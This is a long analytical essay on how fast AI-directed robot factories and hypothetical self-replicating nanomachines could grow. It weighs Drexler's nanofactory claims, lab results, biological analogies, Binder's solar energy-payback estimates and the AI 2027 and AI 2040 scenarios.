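The committee reached no verdict on Drexler's factories. His calculations used accepted science, but the machines they described needed parts that nobody could yet make. Researchers can use a computer model to check that a structure would be stable and still not know how to build it. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed or the energy efficiency that such factories would eventually achieve. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

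This assessment doesn't rule anything out, and Open Philanthropy said it had found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But it is a reason not to treat his figures, including the one-hour copying time, as forecasts. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed research that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found that this judgement relied on very few sources and seemed to be about the free-floating assemblers proposed in 1986.

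### Doubts about diamond-like machines

Later critics focused on whether tiny, stiff parts would behave like ordinary machine parts. One difficulty is that so many of their atoms are on the surface. In a cube ten atoms wide, about 49 per cent of the atoms are on the surface, compared with about 0.6 per cent in a cube a thousand atoms wide. Surface atoms have fewer neighbours to bond with, so they may rearrange or bond to a part that is meant to slide past them.

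The physicist Richard Jones, author of *Soft Machines*, did not think Drexler's approach broke any physical law. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *which ways to advanced nanotechnology*, he wrote that some of its supporters underestimate strong surface forces and Brownian motion, the random jostling of small particles. He preferred machines that use these effects, as proteins do when they fold.

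Freitas and Merkle replied in a 2008 letter, published by the Foresight Institute, that several of Jones's points were well-known research challenges and "not showstoppers". The Nanofactory Collaboration, which works on diamond-like machines, lists unsolved technical problems and calls the list almost certainly incomplete.

Moriarty thought that molecular manufacturing would be feasible only with a limited range of materials. If he is right, somebody might build a very good machine for making one kind of material, but it could not supply a whole economy. If Jones's objections are right, they would rule out dry, diamond-like machinery or make it much less efficient, but they would not affect soft machines that work in water.

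### What living cells show

Cells contain working molecular machines, so heat and quantum effects don't make such machines impossible. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Drexler points out that ribosomes perform all the basic operations his factories would need, though in a very different setting. The bacterial ribosome's roughly 55 proteins and several RNA molecules can assemble themselves in a test tube.

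But a ribosome makes only proteins, and a cell mainly makes more cells. The National Research Council found that biology is more adaptable than Smalley had allowed. Some enzymes work at temperatures and pressures far outside the normal range for life, and engineers have altered proteins to recognise explosives and poison gas, but these abilities are still far from making a steel beam or a computer chip.

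Cells also need energy. Bacteria in a vat must be fed sugar to multiply. Plants capture their own energy, but crops typically store only about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, whereas solar panels convert about 20 per cent. To get the same energy, an economy that relied on photosynthesis would need roughly twenty times as much land as one that relied on solar panels.

The forum post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* makes a stronger case for biology. Molecular machines build human beings, who build power stations, so an AI might design a species that carries industrial plans in its DNA and combines living tissue with machinery.

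Humans show that biology can produce an industrial economy, but they rely on large bodies, long training and existing tools to build it. A designed species would still have to build full-size power stations and chip factories, however fast it reproduced.

A commenter on the post, who credited Davidson with the underlying point, objected that the proposal would require more than animals have ever done. Either millions of fly-sized creatures would have to join together without overheating, or single flies would need abilities that no fly has. Another commenter suggested giving each fly an antenna so a central AI could steer it. This might solve the problem of instructing the flies, but it would not make them strong enough to shape metal.

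### What laboratories have built

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) divides the path to Drexler's factories into five steps: moving atoms mechanically, building a three-dimensional structure that way, making a motor, making an assembler, and producing an object large enough to see. Rintamaki supports the idea and planned to do experiments himself, but found clear success only at the first step.

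In 1990, researchers at IBM spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on nickel cooled to about −269°C. A Japanese team came closer to Drexler's method in 2003 by using the tip of a microscope to pick up and put down single silicon atoms at about −195°C. Others have placed single phosphorus atoms in silicon by removing hydrogen from chosen spots on its surface. A later group built a rewritable one-kilobyte memory by arranging single atoms.

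All these structures are flat or nearly flat. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a minimal set of tools for building diamond, but by 2024 nobody had published experiments directly following it up. Another commenter on the forum post, who had followed Freitas and Merkle's project since its early days, wrote that it gradually stopped because diamond-like surfaces were so hard to work with.

Building with a microscope would also be slow. Even if it could place one atom every second without a mistake, the smallest assembler in *Nanosystems* would take almost eight months to build, and a cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre wide would take about 5,600 years. Much smaller arms could work faster, but someone would have to build the first one.

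These experiments also involved too few atoms to measure the error rates that Drexler needs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that errors are rarer than one in 100 million, a laboratory would need about 300 million successes in a row.

DNA assembly avoids the problem of speed. In a method called DNA origami, short strands of DNA floating in a liquid fold a long strand into a planned shape. Billions of copies can form at once, typically over several hours. But simple self-assembly does not correct its mistakes. If each strand has a 99.9 per cent chance of attaching correctly, a structure with 200 strands comes out perfect 82 per cent of the time. With 10,000 strands, only about one copy in 22,000 is perfect. Manufacturers can remove faulty pieces between stages, as cells do, but this requires extra machinery.

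AI has advanced furthest with proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein will fold into, a problem scientists had expected to be much harder. By 2025, researchers were also using AI to design proteins that do not exist in nature, including simple enzymes. But each of these proteins is a single component, and living cells or laboratory equipment have to make it. Earlier researchers had gone a little further with a natural protein that acts as a molecular motor. According to the National Research Council, they built it into a tiny device and could stop and restart the motor by adding and removing zinc.

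| Approach | What people have built | What a self-copying factory would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning probes | Flat patterns of atoms, placed one at a time | Three-dimensional parts, motors and vast numbers of arms |
| DNA assembly | Small shapes that fold themselves in a liquid | Error correction, stiffer materials and a way to make its own DNA |
| AI protein design | New proteins, including simple enzymes | Proteins that work together as a factory and make non-biological products |

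### The missing tools

The stiff parts that Drexler wants would be easiest to make with tools built from such parts, but those tools do not exist. He proposes to reach them in steps, starting with soft molecular machines that self-assemble in a liquid. These would build slightly stiffer and more precise machines, and later generations would work without the liquid. Jones doubts that soft machines could ever lead to hard ones. If he is right, progress with DNA and proteins will improve engineered biology but will not lead to a diamond-like factory.

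In the mid-2010s, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a fellow researcher, told Open Philanthropy that a version powerful enough to change society might take only a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Jones, Moriarty and the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle had suggested that the first assembler or molecular factory might arrive between 2015 and 2019. By 2024, Rintamaki could not find even a motor made by mechanosynthesis.

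The missed date is weak evidence that the idea cannot work, because hardly anyone was trying. The US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in 2015 but had no focused programme for atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler blames the slow progress on a lack of agreement about whether the technology is feasible and how to develop it. Jones thinks the main difficulty is the science itself. If so, even a very large number of AI researchers would have to wait for experiments.

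## How fast could very small self-copying machines grow?

Freitas and Merkle suggest that a nanoscale machine could copy itself in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, while Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times of days or weeks in the nanotechnology stage. At the faster speed, one kilogram of machines would grow to outweigh the Earth in less than a day, so a shortage of energy or materials would slow them long before then. Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, but the energy supply limits their growth however small they are.

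### Why small machines copy themselves faster

Suppose an engineer halves every dimension of a machine and of everything it makes. Its tools travel half as far in each operation, so at the same speed they finish in half the time. Each copy contains an eighth as much material and has twice as much surface per kilogram, so it can take in material and get rid of heat faster relative to its mass.

| Length | Mass | Surface per kilogram | Time to make a copy |
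|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 1/5 | 1/125 | 5 | 1/5 |
| 1/1,000 | One billionth | 1,000 | 1/1,000 |

Freitas and Merkle describe the same rule for a nanofactory that joins small parts into larger ones in stages. Adding a stage twice the size of the last multiplies the factory's mass by eight but its output by only four, so the factory takes twice as long to produce its own mass. This makes copying time proportional to the cube root of mass. In living things, copying time rises with the fourth root of mass, so a thousandfold cut in mass makes copying about 5.6 times as fast, rather than ten times.

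Small machines keep their surface-area advantage only while they stay spread out. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's forum version pointed out that a large heap of them would shed heat no faster than one big object of the same shape. Engineers can also give large machines more surface area by making them flat. Across a whole industry, layout may therefore matter more than the size of each machine.

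### A machine shop at one-fifth scale

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, by an engineer who commented on Binder's work, estimates that a miniature metalworking shop could copy itself in about five weeks. The shop is a shed about a metre across, containing a small robot and ordinary machine tools at a fifth of their usual size. A human machinist would need about a year to build a second machine shop. The small tools work five times as fast, and the robot gets four times as much done because it never rests, but it is clumsier than a person, which doubles the time. The result is 1 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years.

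At full size, the same robot would need about six months. Shrinking therefore accounts for most of the gain, and it does not require near-atomic precision. The small machines could multiply first and build full-size equipment only at the end. Matching the mass of one ordinary machine shop would take 125 of them, which is about seven doublings, or 35 weeks.

Some processes don't follow this rule. A small oven loses heat faster relative to what it holds, and a steel mill has a minimum practical size because a small pool of molten steel cools too quickly. The time heat takes to spread through a part is proportional to the square of the part's thickness. As machines shrink, their electric motors have to be larger relative to the machines they drive.

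The five-week estimate also leaves out much of the work. For each copy, people would have to supply about 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the AI that controls the robot would run in a distant data centre. The estimate therefore covers a machine shop with suppliers, not a whole industry.

### Bacteria, flies and rats

Animals copy everything they consist of. Davidson and Hadshar mention bacteria that double in hours, but doubt that anything so simple could build a modern economy. They prefer the example of animals with brains, which can adjust complicated behaviour to what they sense. This is a reasonable precaution, though a machine need not carry its own brain. The robot in the miniature machine shop gets its instructions over WiFi. This would save mass and copying time, but somebody would still have to build the data centres that send the instructions.

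Davidson and Hadshar start their fruit fly estimate with one male and one female at 29°C. An egg takes seven days to become an adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. They count 202 adults after eight days. That is 101 times the original number, or 6.7 doublings, so each doubling takes about 1.2 days.

The total of 202 is correct only if the female lays 100 eggs at the start and another 100 a day later. With only 100 eggs, there would be 102 flies, and the population would double every 1.4 days. But flies keep laying after the eighth day, and counting those eggs lowers the long-run doubling time to about 1.1 days. The estimate of roughly a day therefore holds under ideal conditions.

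Those conditions include the survival of every egg and as much food as the flies can eat. If only one egg in ten became an adult, the long-run doubling time would still rise only to about two days, because each fly lays so many eggs. Food is a much bigger problem, since after 60 days at 1.2 days per doubling, two flies weighing a milligram each would have more than two million tonnes of descendants.

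Rats are a more cautious comparison than flies. Davidson and Hadshar take the rats' six-week doubling time from a school biology textbook. If a rat weighs 300 grams, the fourth-root rule predicts that a rat population will take about 23 times as long to double as a fly population. The actual ratio is about 35, which is fairly close for such different animals.

| Organism | Doubling time | Growth rate per year | Source of energy |
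|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest microalgae | About 2 hours | About 3,000 | Sunlight |
| Fruit fly | About 1.2 days | About 210 | Food |
| Duckweed | 1.3 to 4.5 days | 56 to 190 | Sunlight |
| Rat | About 6 weeks | About 6 | Food |

Even the rat's growth rate is almost nine times the rate needed for one doubling a year.

### Ready-made food

A fly starts with materials that other organisms have already made. The reader who raised the problem of heaps argued that this is the main reason animals multiply so quickly. By this reader's rough figures, turning food into animal tissue takes about 1 megajoule per kilogram, while making industrial machinery from rock takes about 100. Machines that fed on plants and animals could also grow quickly, but only until they had consumed the biosphere, which the reader put at roughly a trillion tonnes.

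Another reader proposed breeding a gram of engineered flies into 10 billion robot bodies of 100 kilograms each. This would take 50 doublings, or 100 days at two days per doubling. But the bodies would weigh a billion tonnes in total, so the flies would have to eat at least that much.

One of the original authors responded to the argument about food by pointing to duckweed, a floating plant that makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. The first reader replied that duckweed has no trunk or deep roots, and that nearly all its cells gather light or nutrients. It also takes carbon from the air and minerals from water, so it doesn't have to extract metal from ore.

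Both points are sound. Duckweed shows that sunlight can support very fast growth without ready-made food, but it grows that fast because it is little more than a thin solar collector. A robot economy would have to put much of its energy into machines that collect no light.

### The fastest speed or the slowest?

Davidson and Hadshar called days or weeks an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. A reader of their forum version thought it should be a lower bound. The reader argued that there is no reason to expect evolution to find the fastest possible design, and that nobody would treat a cheetah's speed as the limit for a robot.

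One author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but did not accept that the figure was a lower bound. Engineers might design something that multiplies faster than a fly. But flies may lack the physical and mental abilities needed to rebuild an economy, and a machine with those abilities might take longer to copy itself. The author settled on calling the figure an estimate of the maximum speed, which could be too high or too low.

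Engineers have often beaten evolution at a single task, such as building cars that outrun cheetahs, but they have not yet beaten it at making something that runs, repairs itself and reproduces.

The research organisation Epoch AI objected to the whole method in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026). It accepts fruit flies as proof that physical things can double very quickly, but calls the comparison weak evidence and "prone to reference class tennis", meaning that each side can choose the animal that suits its case. Switching from flies to rats makes the estimated growth 35 times slower, and biology gives no reason to think either animal is the better guide to a machine.

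Epoch AI recommends choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do, and working out how long development would take or what resources it would need. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of this approach, Binder's study of how fast an automated economy could expand its energy supply.

### The energy limit

Binder's test begins with energy payback time, which is how long an energy source must run to produce the energy it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. As with the payback time of a factory, this sets a maximum growth rate, even if everything else were free:

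g ≤ 1/T

Here g is the growth rate and T is the energy payback time, so the doubling time is at least 0.69 × T. For the panel with a ten-day payback time, the minimum is about a week.

Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so they could not double faster than about every eight months. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's proposal cited energy payback times of one to four years and concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself. That limit is somewhat too slow because it treats payback time as doubling time. Another reader replied, more importantly, that the limit applies only to present panels, and that duckweed shows how much faster a solar-powered system could recover its energy.

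### A solar grid built to last a year

Binder designed a system to find out how much faster growth could be. Today's solar panels are heavy because they must survive outdoors for 25 years. Fast growth favours cheaper, short-lived equipment, so he designed everything to last one year.

His panel is a plastic film that machines would roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4.08 megajoules to make, roughly half of it for the plastic. At a sunny site, it delivers an average of 40 watts, so it takes about 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days, to generate the energy used to make it.

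An economy also needs power at night and in places far from the panels. Binder adds batteries and aluminium power lines that run at half a million volts. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it as the iron rusts.

| Length of power line | Payback without storage | Payback with storage | With storage, at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
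| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days | 9.9 days |

Battery storage shortens the payback time when power has to travel long distances. Without batteries, a power line must be sized for the midday peak and sits idle all night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal as a line that carries steady power.

The last column shows the case where making each material takes only the minimum energy that the laws of thermodynamics require. Better technology could go below that only by using less material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice their minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

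The design depends on parts nobody has yet used at this scale. Manufacturers do not mass-produce such perovskite panels, and researchers have shown that the battery's catalyst works for hundreds of hours, not a year. Binder offers a simpler catalyst as a fallback, but it would lower the battery's efficiency from about 55 to 50 per cent. Growth would slow to yearly doubling only if the payback time were many times longer than estimated.

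### Adding the factories and the delays

The payback times above leave out the energy needed to build smelters, panel factories and other plants. This matters more when growth is fast, because the average plant has had less time to produce anything. At a growth rate of g, the average age of the plants is 1/g, so if industry grows at 0.1 a day, the average plant is ten days old.

Binder calculates how long each plant must run before it has processed as much energy as it took to build. For example, he designs an aluminium smelting cell that takes 2.6 terajoules to build. Each year it makes 810 tonnes of aluminium, which take about 62 terajoules to produce, so it breaks even after about 16 days. Adding up all the processes gives

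g × (T + Sg) = 1

where T is the payback time without factories and S measures how much energy the factories add. For the system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power line, T is 10.4 days and S is 154 days squared. The equation then gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year, which means doubling in 13 days.

Construction lags slow growth further. Most plants would take two or three weeks to build, and those that run hottest would take up to five, because new furnace linings crack if heated quickly. Refining copper takes about a week, and a solar field finished at sunset produces no power until morning.

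| System | Payback time | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| Local, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

These figures assume that all the factories are close together. Binder finds doubling times of about ten days to a month when allowing up to twelve days for transport and waiting between production steps.

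The factory estimates are the least certain part. Binder had the AI model Claude design the lightest plant for each process and estimate how long the plant would take to build. As a check, he repeated the calculation for the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, using the amount of capital that today's industries need. Its doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, not counting construction lags. The system could therefore double in about a month without Claude's lighter factories, although it would still need the new panels and batteries.

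Growth this fast could not last long. People now use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, and covering all the world's land with these panels would provide about 6,000. Growing from the first figure to the second would take a little over eight doublings, or about four and a half months at 16 days each. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, both used in the perovskite, would run out at around 100 terawatts, after two or three doublings. Industry could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible.

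### Would nanotechnology be faster?

Nanotechnology would face the same limits if it had to store power overnight or send it across a country. A battery stores energy in chemical bonds, and making its materials also means forming and breaking bonds, so building storage always takes substantial energy. Binder's battery takes 3.8 megajoules to make for every megajoule it can deliver per discharge. Power lines lose energy through electrical resistance, and smaller machines would not change how much metal a line needs. Electrical equipment accounts for almost two thirds of the energy needed to build the 1,000-kilometre system. Binder therefore expects a nanotechnological economy of this kind to double in weeks as well.

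Machines that did all their work where the sunlight fell could avoid both problems. The thickness of the solar collector would then limit how fast they could grow, and Binder cannot rule out on energy grounds that they could double in several days.

If sunlight provides 40 watts per square metre and a kilogram of machinery takes 100 megajoules to make, the growth rate is limited by how much material each square metre has to support, so the machinery would have to be thin to grow quickly.

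| Material per square metre, including the collector | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 grams | 7 hours | 5 hours |
| 100 grams | 3 days | 2 days |
| 1 kilogram | 29 days | 20 days |
| 10 kilograms | 290 days | 200 days |

This calculation does not depend on the size of the individual machines. A kilogram of nanomachines needs as much sunlight as a kilogram of ordinary robots if both take the same energy to make. The machines could double every 17 minutes on sunlight only if they and their collectors together weighed no more than about half a gram per square metre. The light-absorbing layers of Binder's panel alone weigh almost five grams per square metre. Freitas and Merkle's copying time might be possible with a supply of concentrated fuel, but not for an economy that ran on sunlight.

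Algae come closer to that speed by living as single cells or thin layers. But they don't generate electricity, hold up large structures or send energy over long distances, and an industrial economy has to do all three.

### Chips and complex machines

Energy payback time limits how fast the whole economy can grow, but slower industries could keep growth below that limit. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with the energy supply, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips. These products have long supply chains and many precise production steps, so he finds it much harder to estimate their minimum production times from physical principles. The 30 days he allows for producing an advanced chip is almost twice the energy system's 16-day doubling time.

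His input-output data imply that the economy could grow at up to 1.15 a year with today's production methods, if plants ran around the clock and there were no offices or other facilities for people. If energy cost nothing, the maximum would rise only to about 1.5, a doubling every five and a half months. The solar power system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power line could grow at about 16 a year. To keep up with it, the industries that make machines, metals and chips would have to expand about ten times as fast as their present methods allow.

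## Does each stage need the one before it?

Davidson and Hadshar present the stages in order, but one of them told a reader of the forum version of their paper that they had not meant to rule out skipping a stage. A stage could be skipped if it only makes the next one come sooner, but not if it supplies something the next one needs to begin.

### What the stages supply

Human workers directed by AI could build the first large robot factories, along with the chip plants and power stations that serve them. People have to do this work until robots can, but they don't need AI direction to do it, because they already build robots and power stations without it.

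If AI direction of human labour multiplies what people build by a factor F, robot production starts log₂(F) doublings ahead. With a doubling time of one year, a tenfold gain would save about 3.3 years, and a gain of two or three times would save 12 to 19 months. The full saving requires the gain to reach the industries that make robots and power equipment, since a gain in food processing, for example, would not help much.

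Robot factories could supply nanotechnology research with laboratories, microscopes, pure chemicals, electricity and computing power. All of these already exist in smaller quantities, so the research does not strictly need robot factories. Factories might still be needed afterwards if nanoscale machines could make only a few materials. Ordinary factories would then have to make everything else, and the third stage would add to the second rather than replace it.

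### Does a speed limit bring on nanotechnology?

Davidson and Hadshar expect the third stage to begin once robot factories cannot build large objects any faster, because it will then be worthwhile to make the machines smaller.

This gives people a reason to want nanotechnology, but it does not mean they will be able to invent it. A cure for tuberculosis would have been enormously valuable for centuries, yet doctors had no effective drug until the 1940s.

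The incentive to build small machines also exists long before large machines reach their limit. A machine that doubles every week offers 52 times the growth rate of an industry that doubles every year, but only about four times that of an industry that doubles every month, so the reward is greatest early on. Near the limit, however, engineers have used up the easier ways to speed up production, so they would probably put more of their effort into small machines.

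Machines might also get smaller gradually. In a comment on *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, the engineer who proposed the miniature machine shop suggested letting machine size vary from one generation to the next. Most of the economy of tiny machines would stay at whatever size grows fastest, while a small part would make full-sized goods. There would then be no clear boundary between robot factories and very small machines.

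But the engineer judged a fifth of normal size, the scale of the miniature shop, to be the best choice. If that is close to the fastest scale, shrinking machines to gain speed would stop at ones a person could pick up. Machines a few hundred atoms across would then take a separate invention, which the growth of robot factories would not guarantee.

### The case for going straight to nanotechnology

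Several readers of Davidson and Hadshar's proposal thought a superintelligent AI would have little use for robot factories. One suspected it could develop nanotechnology with "1 lab and a few days". Another thought nanotechnology might be easier for such an AI than getting clumsy humanoid robots to work in the real world, and quicker to improve by trial and error.

The argument is strong because small machines might multiply so fast. One reader estimates that everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. A gram of self-copying machines would need 60 doublings to match that. At one doubling a week, this would take 14 months, in which time robots that double yearly would have little more than doubled. Even a long head start for the robots would hardly matter. If the small machines instead doubled every 16 days, Binder's figure for an advanced solar economy, they would take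 about two years and eight months and still overtake the robots.

Much of the disagreement is about how capable the AI is, so both sides could be right about AIs of different ability. One of the original authors explained that the proposal assumes abundant AI labour at the level of top human experts and "nothing stronger". According to the original note, growth could be faster if AI developed advanced nanotechnology before an industrial explosion.

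Another reader asked where such a powerful AI would come from. If it needed far more chips than exist today, robot factories would have to expand industry before anyone could build it, so that stage would not be skipped. This objection fails if better software can produce superintelligence on existing chips.

### Breeding robots before building them

A different shortcut uses biology. The reader who proposed breeding fly-sized organisms into 10 billion robot bodies wanted to combine the fast reproduction of small animals with the strength of large ones. The organisms would do all their multiplying while small, then merge and change over a few weeks into large working bodies, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. These bodies would build ordinary mines and factories, which would make power equipment, chips and conventional robots.

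This would put very small replicators before robot factories, reversing the order of the last two stages. It would also avoid the hardest problems of dry, diamond-like machinery, because living things already copy themselves and grow muscles and brains.

One of the original authors doubted that the organisms could merge, because metamorphosis reorganises one animal and the author knew of no case in which it combines millions. The author also noted that larger and more sophisticated organisms take longer to reproduce. That objection is weaker, because the large bodies in this plan never reproduce. If breeding took 100 days, even adding three months of assembly would not quite double the total time.

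Designing the organisms is the bigger obstacle. A critic argued that there are so many possible designs that only a superintelligent AI with a deep understanding of biology could search them, and that a working design might not exist. The proposer thought that even an AI close to human level might succeed with fast, accurate simulations of chemistry and biology. The critic replied that building such simulations would require the same deep understanding. Nobody has shown that either side is right, but the proposal needs an advance in biology at least as large as the advance in robotics it would replace.

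### Why experiments take time

However well an AI reasons, it has to test its designs. For example, confirming an error rate below one in 100 million would take 300 million flawless operations. At one operation a second, a single microscope would need nine and a half years to perform them, while a thousand microscopes would need three and a half days.

More equipment shortens this test because the operations can happen at the same time. It helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A project that needs 50 month-long experiments in sequence takes more than four years, even with a thousand laboratories. A more capable AI could learn more from each result and need fewer experiments, but to finish in a few days it would have to get almost everything right on the first attempt.

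Simulation could replace some experiments, but a reader pointed out that accurate simulations might need far more computing power than exists today. In that case, AI would have to rely on human workers and clumsy robots until industry had built more chips.

Another reader replied that even crude nanotechnology could remove this obstacle. The first machines might waste a lot of energy and work only in a vacuum at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. But if they could copy themselves until they filled a beaker, they could test about a billion designs at once. This would help only after someone had built the first self-copying machine, which is the hardest step. The reader accepted that a shortage of computing power could still delay that step.

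### How to estimate the development time

Epoch AI thinks people who discuss AI have studied its potential capabilities much more closely than the difficulty of developing particular technologies. It quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds very rapid progress in AI plausible, but says that whether the agents could develop those technologies so quickly depends on how difficult the technologies are.

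Its first step is to define a technology. The second is to specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and the third is to estimate how long the technology would take to develop. Researchers would then change the assumptions in the second step to see which ones matter.

An estimate for the three-stage model might start with a million AI systems, as good as top experts, trying to develop a desktop factory that can make its own motors and wiring and copy itself in a month from purchased chemicals. It would compare their progress in today's laboratories with their progress in the much larger laboratories that robot factories could build.

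A simple model of the development time is

T = n × (e + h/s)

Here n is the number of experiments that must happen one after another, e is the time to set up and run each one, h is how long human researchers would think between experiments, and s is how many times faster the AI thinks. If human researchers needed 120 successive experiments, with a month for each and two months of thought in between, they would take 30 years. The table shows the result for an AI that thinks 100 times as fast.

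| Time per experiment | 120 successive experiments | 24 successive experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One month, in existing laboratories | 10 years | 2 years |
| One week, in expanded laboratories | 2.5 years | 6 months |

These inputs are invented, but they show what researchers would have to find out. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast only cuts the work from 30 years to ten, because the experiments take as long as before. If it also needs only a fifth as many experiments, it could finish in two years, before Binder's automated economy had first doubled its energy supply. If it needs all 120 experiments, robot factories would have years to build better laboratories, which could greatly shorten the rest of the work. The factories are not strictly necessary in either case.

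Epoch AI argues that researchers can estimate the least a superintelligence could do, in response to the objection that nobody can predict what it would do. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, more capable systems could too. If the expert-level systems would probably fail, researchers could then debate what extra ability they would need.

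Epoch AI also cites past predictions that succeeded. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years before they were in use. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they support its case, and they show only that engineers can recognise a possible technology early. The third step requires an estimate of development time, which Tsiolkovsky could not have derived from his equation.

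In his work on nanotechnology, Drexler describes machines that might work and a rough path towards them, but he likewise does not calculate how long a specified AI workforce would take to build them.

### Rival schedules

The best-known alternative schedule is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028 and machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

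The scenario merges the first two stages. By mid-2028, the United States and China are setting up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. High pay attracts people who have lost their jobs, and AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build robot factories. By the end of the year, the factories make a million robots a month. Directed labour therefore starts building the robot economy before human workers reach their limits.

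A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's proposal gave other reasons why the two stages might run side by side. Existing workplaces depend on unwritten knowledge, such as which screw to tighten before starting a particular machine, and AI would need time to learn it. Governments may protect jobs, and companies may refuse to share trade secrets with an AI provider. It could be easier to build a fully automated supply chain in a separate zone while people kept working elsewhere.

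The AI Futures Project estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to be self-sufficient, and faster while it could trade with the rest of the economy. In the scenario, economic growth speeds up by a factor of about 30 over a few years. An economy that doubled every 20 years at the start would double about every eight months by the end.

The robot expansion in *AI 2027* is much faster than Binder's estimate for the transition. If full automation began in mid-2028 and energy output took four years to double, the first doubling would come in mid-2032. In the scenario, robots have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. But Binder assumes that production methods stay the same, while the scenario's factories use designs generations ahead of today's. Trade with the ordinary economy can also explain fast growth while the robot sector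 is small, but not once that sector is as large as the rest of the economy.

The scenario's superintelligent AI still builds robot factories first, even after the equivalent of a century of thought. Very small replicators appear only as a later possibility, as an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Other organisms would turn the algae into useful products, and floating factories would use those products to make rockets and more factories. The two-month figure is plausible, because if one cell covers a ten-billionth of a square metre, its descendants would need about 82 doublings, or 41 days, to cover the oceans, given enough light and nutrients.

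*AI 2040*, a later scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, changes the order of the stages more. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development that leaves time to make AI safe.

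Industry grows quickly during the delay. In Reserve's *Buying Into the Singularity*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says the economy could double within a year with roughly human-level AI. In that case, most of the industrial explosion would come before superintelligence, and robot factories would have years to expand before any AI could skip them.

The plan also limits industrial growth. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, participating countries cap the growth of robots and computing power at fourfold a year. The United States may have 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for each new one costs about $200,000. In the scenario, US output still grows by slightly more than 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every 14 months. The reviewer expects growth of 30 to 60 per cent a year, or a doubling every one and a half to two and a half years.

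| Schedule | What happens to the stages |
|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Usually in order, but people might skip one |
| *AI 2027* | Directed workers build robot factories from the start; very small replicators might follow |
| *AI 2040* | Robots spread for years before superintelligence, under a limit on their growth |
| Straight to nanotechnology | A superintelligent AI does not wait for robot factories |
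| Bred robots | Small organisms multiply first and large ones then build factories |

*AI 2027* differs from Davidson and Hadshar mostly on speed. A reader who compared the two accounts thought Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion might be two to four times slower, and one of the authors replied that the two accounts were not "too far apart".

### How industrial growth speeds up AI

Robot factories can build chip factories and power stations, which let people run more AI systems and test more ideas for improving them. Better AI can then design better factories. In Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for a self-improving loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. Industry could therefore keep AI improving even if software progress slowed.

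The size of this effect depends on what limits AI progress. Larsen expects AI to go from matching human researchers to vastly exceeding them within a few months to a few years. If better software is enough, AI would become superintelligent before new factories made much difference. But if AI needs much more computing power, progress has to wait for industry to build it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that limits on computing and on the speed of building factories would together produce a long feedback cycle.

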